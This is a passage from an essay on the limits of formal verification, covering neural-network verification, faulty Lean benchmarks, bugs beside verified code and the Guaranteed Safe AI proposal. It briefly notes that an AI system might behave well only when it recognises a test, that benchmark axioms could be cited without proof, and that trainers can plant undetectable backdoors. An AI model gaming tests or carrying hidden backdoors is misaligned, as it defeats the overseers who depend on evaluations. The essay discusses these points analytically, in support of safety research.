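If the answer is yes, D outputs 0 for 2 and 2, so the checker is wrong. If the answer is no, D adds correctly, so the checker is wrong again. So no such checker can exist. The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. D has to behave like a program without the property when the checker answers yes, and like one with it when the checker answers no.

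The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct, as they did with the 64-bit adder. It also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", and practical tools avoid the limit by allowing that answer.

A buyer can also require designers to supply a formal proof with each program. Finding a proof may be impossibly hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. The buyer will reject some correct programs because their designers found no proof, but that is a safe mistake. A search for new programs can also require proofs. The AI agents that wrote the Kuiper programs, for example, had to produce a proof with each one. A search that scores candidates only on tests may return a program that nobody can prove anything about.

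Some correct programs cannot be proved correct within set theory. One example is a program that adds two numbers correctly unless the first number, in some fixed code, encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, in which case it outputs 0. If set theory is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, no such number exists and the program always adds correctly. But proving this within set theory would also prove that set theory is consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible if it is consistent. In practice, an engineer would delete the exception.

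### The cost of checking a network

A learned network has a fixed number of inputs, each with a limited number of digits, so in principle someone could test every possible combination of input values. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it would take too much computation to be practical.

Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. A verifier typically has to determine whether any input within given ranges can make the network produce a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every such network would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including logic puzzles.

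The puzzle from the discussion of certificates shows why. It had three yes-or-no unknowns and the conditions "p or q", "not p, or r" and "not q, or not r". A network can take p, q and r as inputs between 0 and 1 and add up six numbers:

- For each condition, it calculates 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the condition's terms and "not p" counts as 1 − p. For yes-or-no inputs, this is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails.
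- For each unknown, it calculates max(0, 2p − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2p), and likewise for q and r. This is 1 only if the input is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

The output reaches 6 only if every unknown is a clear yes or no and every condition holds. The inputs p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 give 6. Setting all three inputs to one half gives only 3, because the second kind of term penalises undecided inputs. So anyone who can always tell whether the output of such a network stays below 6 can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The same construction works with 300 unknowns.

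Katz and colleagues nevertheless built a verifier, Reluplex, and used it on 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be either on or off. That allows up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, but Reluplex could rule out most of them in large groups.

Newer tools usually begin by calculating a range for each unit. Each range always includes the true value but may be much too wide. If x is between 0 and 1 and a network calculates x − x, a tool that treats the two terms separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1. It can't prove that the result stays below 0.5, although the result is always 0. The tool has to split the range of x into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation for each one, and the number of pieces can become too large to handle.

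Tools using such methods can verify some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. They mostly prove only that small changes to one particular picture don't change its label. A network that labels a lorry as a cloud can meet that specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI researchers, concluded that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

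Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than NP-completeness. Under this hypothesis, solving the hardest logic puzzles with three terms in each condition takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, n. Such a puzzle can be turned into a network whose size is proportional to the puzzle's, so the hypothesis implied that the time to verify networks must also grow exponentially in the worst case. That October, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm that solves these puzzles in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Claims that verification must take exponential time have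 therefore lost their support. Verifying networks is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis, and whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is still an open question.

The new algorithms are still too slow to be useful for verifying networks. Each collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights, and a straightforward translation into a logic puzzle needs around 1,000 unknowns for each weight's multiplication, or 13 million in total. Even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n unknowns would need about 2^3,600 steps, far more than the 2^300 combinations of units that Reluplex started with.

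All of these results concern the worst networks of a given size. The 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible inputs, yet its proof takes eight checks because the designer built it from identical cells. A designer who wants a verifiable network may be able to choose a structure that makes the proof short.

Tests cannot replace a proof if the maker is dishonest. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

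### Proving the wrong thing

A finished and checked proof shows only that a design does what somebody wrote down. Researchers measure how well AI systems prove theorems with collections of problems stated in Lean. The kernel checks every proof but not whether the problems are stated correctly, so the scores can still mislead. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 published versions of five such collections. The audit's programs raised 4,833 warnings about roughly 10,300 problems, and for 398 of the warnings they also produced machine-checked evidence of a defect. More than half of the 398 were in a single collection, ProverBench, mostly because its files declared statements as axioms, which an AI system could cite without proving them.

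These figures aren't an error rate, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and many of the warnings are false alarms about code that is slightly careless but correct. They do show how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim that n − 1 + 1 equals n fails when n is 0. An early version of another collection, CombiBench, described the smallest period of a sequence as a period N such that no smaller number is also a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence, since shifting by zero places changes nothing. No sequence could meet the description, and any conclusion follows from an assumption that nothing can meet.

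A false statement usually does little harm, because nobody can prove it. In a collection of problems, it just lowers the scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable problems, one AI system went from solving none to three, and another from none to two. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the result, because the proof succeeds. The AI system Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 in a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

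Programs find only a small share of such mistakes. A second audit, *Ground False*, judged that 204 of 367 statements in the collection ProofNet did not faithfully express the original problem, and 104 of those were mathematically false. The programs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote could certify only five defects in the original version of ProofNet. People have to find the rest by reading, so it mattered that experts had examined Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it.

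### Two faults next to a proof

Software shows the same problem with higher stakes. Zlib is a widely used data compression library. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it. Lean's developers (2026) reported that lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes a version of the main theorem: compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

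Lean-zip's theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original covers more cases than anyone could test, but it would also hold for two programs that returned their input unchanged and compressed nothing. It also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker sends files made in other ways. Lean-zip has further theorems about parts of the compression method, but the proofs would still have succeeded if a theorem or a requirement had been missing.

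The blogger had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case signs of verification led the agent to give up. Over about 19 hours, sixteen programs fed lean-zip more than 105 million altered files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a very good result for a library of this kind, but it found two faults outside that code.

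One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes of data. Lean-zip didn't check the stated size, tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and the attacker's file can make n equal to 2^64 − 1. The true sum is 2^64 + 23, for which a 64-bit adder outputs 23 and a carry of 1. The runtime ignored the carry, so it reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The adder still worked as its proof guarantees, since A + B = S + 2^64 c, where S is the output and c is the carry.

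### A specification that differed from the standard

Both of lean-zip's faults were outside the proved part. In a dispute over cryptographic software the same year, the reported mistake was in the specification itself. ML-KEM, defined in the American standard FIPS 203, lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to be safe against quantum computers. The company Cryspen publishes an implementation in its libcrux library, with machine-checked proofs for parts of the code.

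In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", responded by reporting three in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. The two companies were already in a dispute over earlier bug reports, but anyone can check the main example with a little arithmetic. One step of ML-KEM calculates 3,329y/2^d and rounds it to the nearest whole number, usually by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832, while the standard gives 0.

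Symbolic Software says that the two disagree on every input for the five values of d in use. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 both give 0 when y = 0.

The program that people ran was correct, but its specification contained a mistake. Checking the proof that the program matched the specification would have exposed the mistake, but the project's settings made the verifier accept that step unchecked. By default, the settings also made the verifier skip checking a false lemma, which stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single binary digit. Trying the specification on y = 0 would have exposed the first mistake in a second, so people who write specifications should test them as they test programs.

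*Verification Theatre*, by Kobeissi of Symbolic Software (2026), later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Four were in specifications and proofs. The other nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in nine years of use of HACL*, an older library. Most of its bugs were in small unverified parts, but the developers twice found one in a specification. The two sides agree almost completely about where bugs survive, although they disagree bitterly about how honestly Cryspen described its work.

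### Guaranteed safe AI

ML-KEM at least has a published standard to compare the specification with. Nobody has published one for "does no harm", which is what people would like to prove about an AI system that acts in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get safety guarantees with numbers attached. It needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the system's outputs
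- a *safety specification*, which states which of those outcomes are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The vehicle with a simple backup controller was a small example of the proposal. Its world model was that the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared and that the network can accelerate it by at most 3. Its specification was never to hit the lorry, and the proof by induction served as the verifier. As in that example, nobody has to understand the AI system itself, so the proposal would suit opaque designs.

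Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone will never be enough for powerful systems, partly because a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the figure below 0.4 per cent.

They don't require a perfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe within the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

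(1 − ε)^n.

For a system that acts ten times a second with an ε of one in a million, this is 96 per cent over an hour but only 42 per cent over a day. A limit of one failure in 10^9 hours would need an ε of about 3 × 10^-14. If the only evidence for the model were that its predictions had never failed, supporting that figure would take the same 342,000 years as testing the design directly. The proposal therefore helps only where people have better evidence for the model than a record of correct predictions, as they do for brakes and digital circuits. Many designs can share a world model, so people need to collect this evidence only once.

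### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal guarantees will not be available in the near future for the dangers that matter most. His first objection is the gap between proofs and physical things, which Fetzer had pointed out in 1988. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which engineers checked with a formal tool. The check did not cover the parachute, the weather or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

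He then asks what it would take to prove that a machine that makes DNA can never make anything harmful. The proof would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed data about a real one to start from, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

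Dickson also doubts that AI will help with the modelling before it is too late, and that anyone could confirm a proof about a physical machine without taking the machine apart. A buyer can check the proof's logic, but she also has to know that the proof describes the machine she is using. If she uses a chatbot over the internet, she can't inspect the machine it runs on.

Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, answers some of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't have to include the temperature of every part, and a proof can cover every temperature below that limit. A monitor can also watch for readings the model didn't predict and switch to a simple backup. Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal never depended on a failure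 rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

Deliberately loose models work for temperatures because physics keeps the possibilities within a useful range. A model that included every possible effect of an unfamiliar virus would include both "harmless" and "kills millions", so a verifier using it would have to reject nearly every order for DNA. Similarly, a range calculation that puts x − x between −1 and 1 can't confirm that the result is small. Ammann has shown how to avoid false guarantees, but in biology that would often mean getting no guarantee at all.

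The DNA example also involves two different specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their easier goals a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This requires comparing each order with a list, which ordinary program verification can handle. Proving that the machine can't make *anything* harmful requires the biology that Dickson describes. The first proof would be very useful, but it wouldn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

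Ammann replies to the general complaint about models that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down. Writing assumptions down is worthwhile, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### Progress since 2024

The three components have not advanced equally. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the expert work of writing proofs, and the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that this hope was justified. There has been no comparable progress in modelling people, cities and diseases.

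ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs Safeguarded AI, the main programme to develop the idea. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In an interview, ARIA (2025) reported that the programme had cancelled the selection for one of its technical areas and was widening another. The widened area had focused on controlling physical systems and now also covers verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. The programme's first major application is now cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

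ARIA presents the change as a response to the rapid progress of AI. The change also moves the programme to an area where Dickson expected formal methods to succeed. Programs interact mostly with other programs and chips, which people built to follow exact rules, so a good model of their environment already exists.

### Where the checking stops

A verifier is itself a program, and someone has to verify it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a very short, invalid proof that Lean accepted. Lean can calculate a value ordinarily or run compiled code to get the answer faster. For one piece of text, the ordinary calculation gave an empty string and the compiled code gave "a truly marvelous proof". Lean accepted both results, which contradict each other, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from a contradiction. The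 fault was in the part of Lean that runs compiled code, which only some proofs use, and Lean's developers fixed it completely within five days.

Someone could prove the compiler correct, but only with another tool, which also needs checking. Logically, this regress never ends, but in practice people stop when the next thing to check is simple enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a complete proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which one person can read in a day, and different people can write their own. Adding a layer of checking is worthwhile only if it removes more doubt than it adds. Proving a checker correct isn't worthwhile if the proof relies on a tool that is larger and less familiar than the checker.

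Every program runs on a physical machine, and the belief that the machine will work tomorrow as it did today rests on observation. In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that no observation can justify this step. People expect the future to resemble the past because it always has, but that argument assumes its own conclusion. Every past observation of a chip fits the theory that it adds correctly, but fits equally well the theory that it adds correctly until 1 January 2030 and then stops. An engineer rejects the second theory because she knows of no physical process that would stop a chip on a particular date, but her knowledge of physical processes also comes from past observations.

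The second theory is plausible for programs, since a programmer can easily include a date. Someone who suspects this need not wait until 2030, because a tool can often prove that a program never reads the clock, even if no person understands the rest of it. Hume's doubt about the chip remains, but it applies equally to simple devices such as an abacus.

Most of these limits also apply to designs that people understand well. Program D is only a few lines long and easy to follow, yet no checker can judge both it and every program like it. An expert who knew ML-KEM thoroughly wrote Cryspen's faulty specification. The engineers who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could explain the purpose of every part, but their calculations left out how wind can make a flexible deck twist, and a moderate gale destroyed the bridge in 1940.

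Understanding a design matters most for how much work its proof takes and for whether its specification captures what people want. People can usually understand a design because it has regular parts, and those parts also tend to shorten its proof, as the adder's cells did. Someone who understands a design may also notice that it does something the specification allows but nobody wanted. If lean-zip had returned its input unchanged, its main theorem would still have been true, but anyone who read the code would have seen that it compressed nothing. Nobody can read an opaque design this way, so users can discover requirements they left out of the specification only through testing or use.
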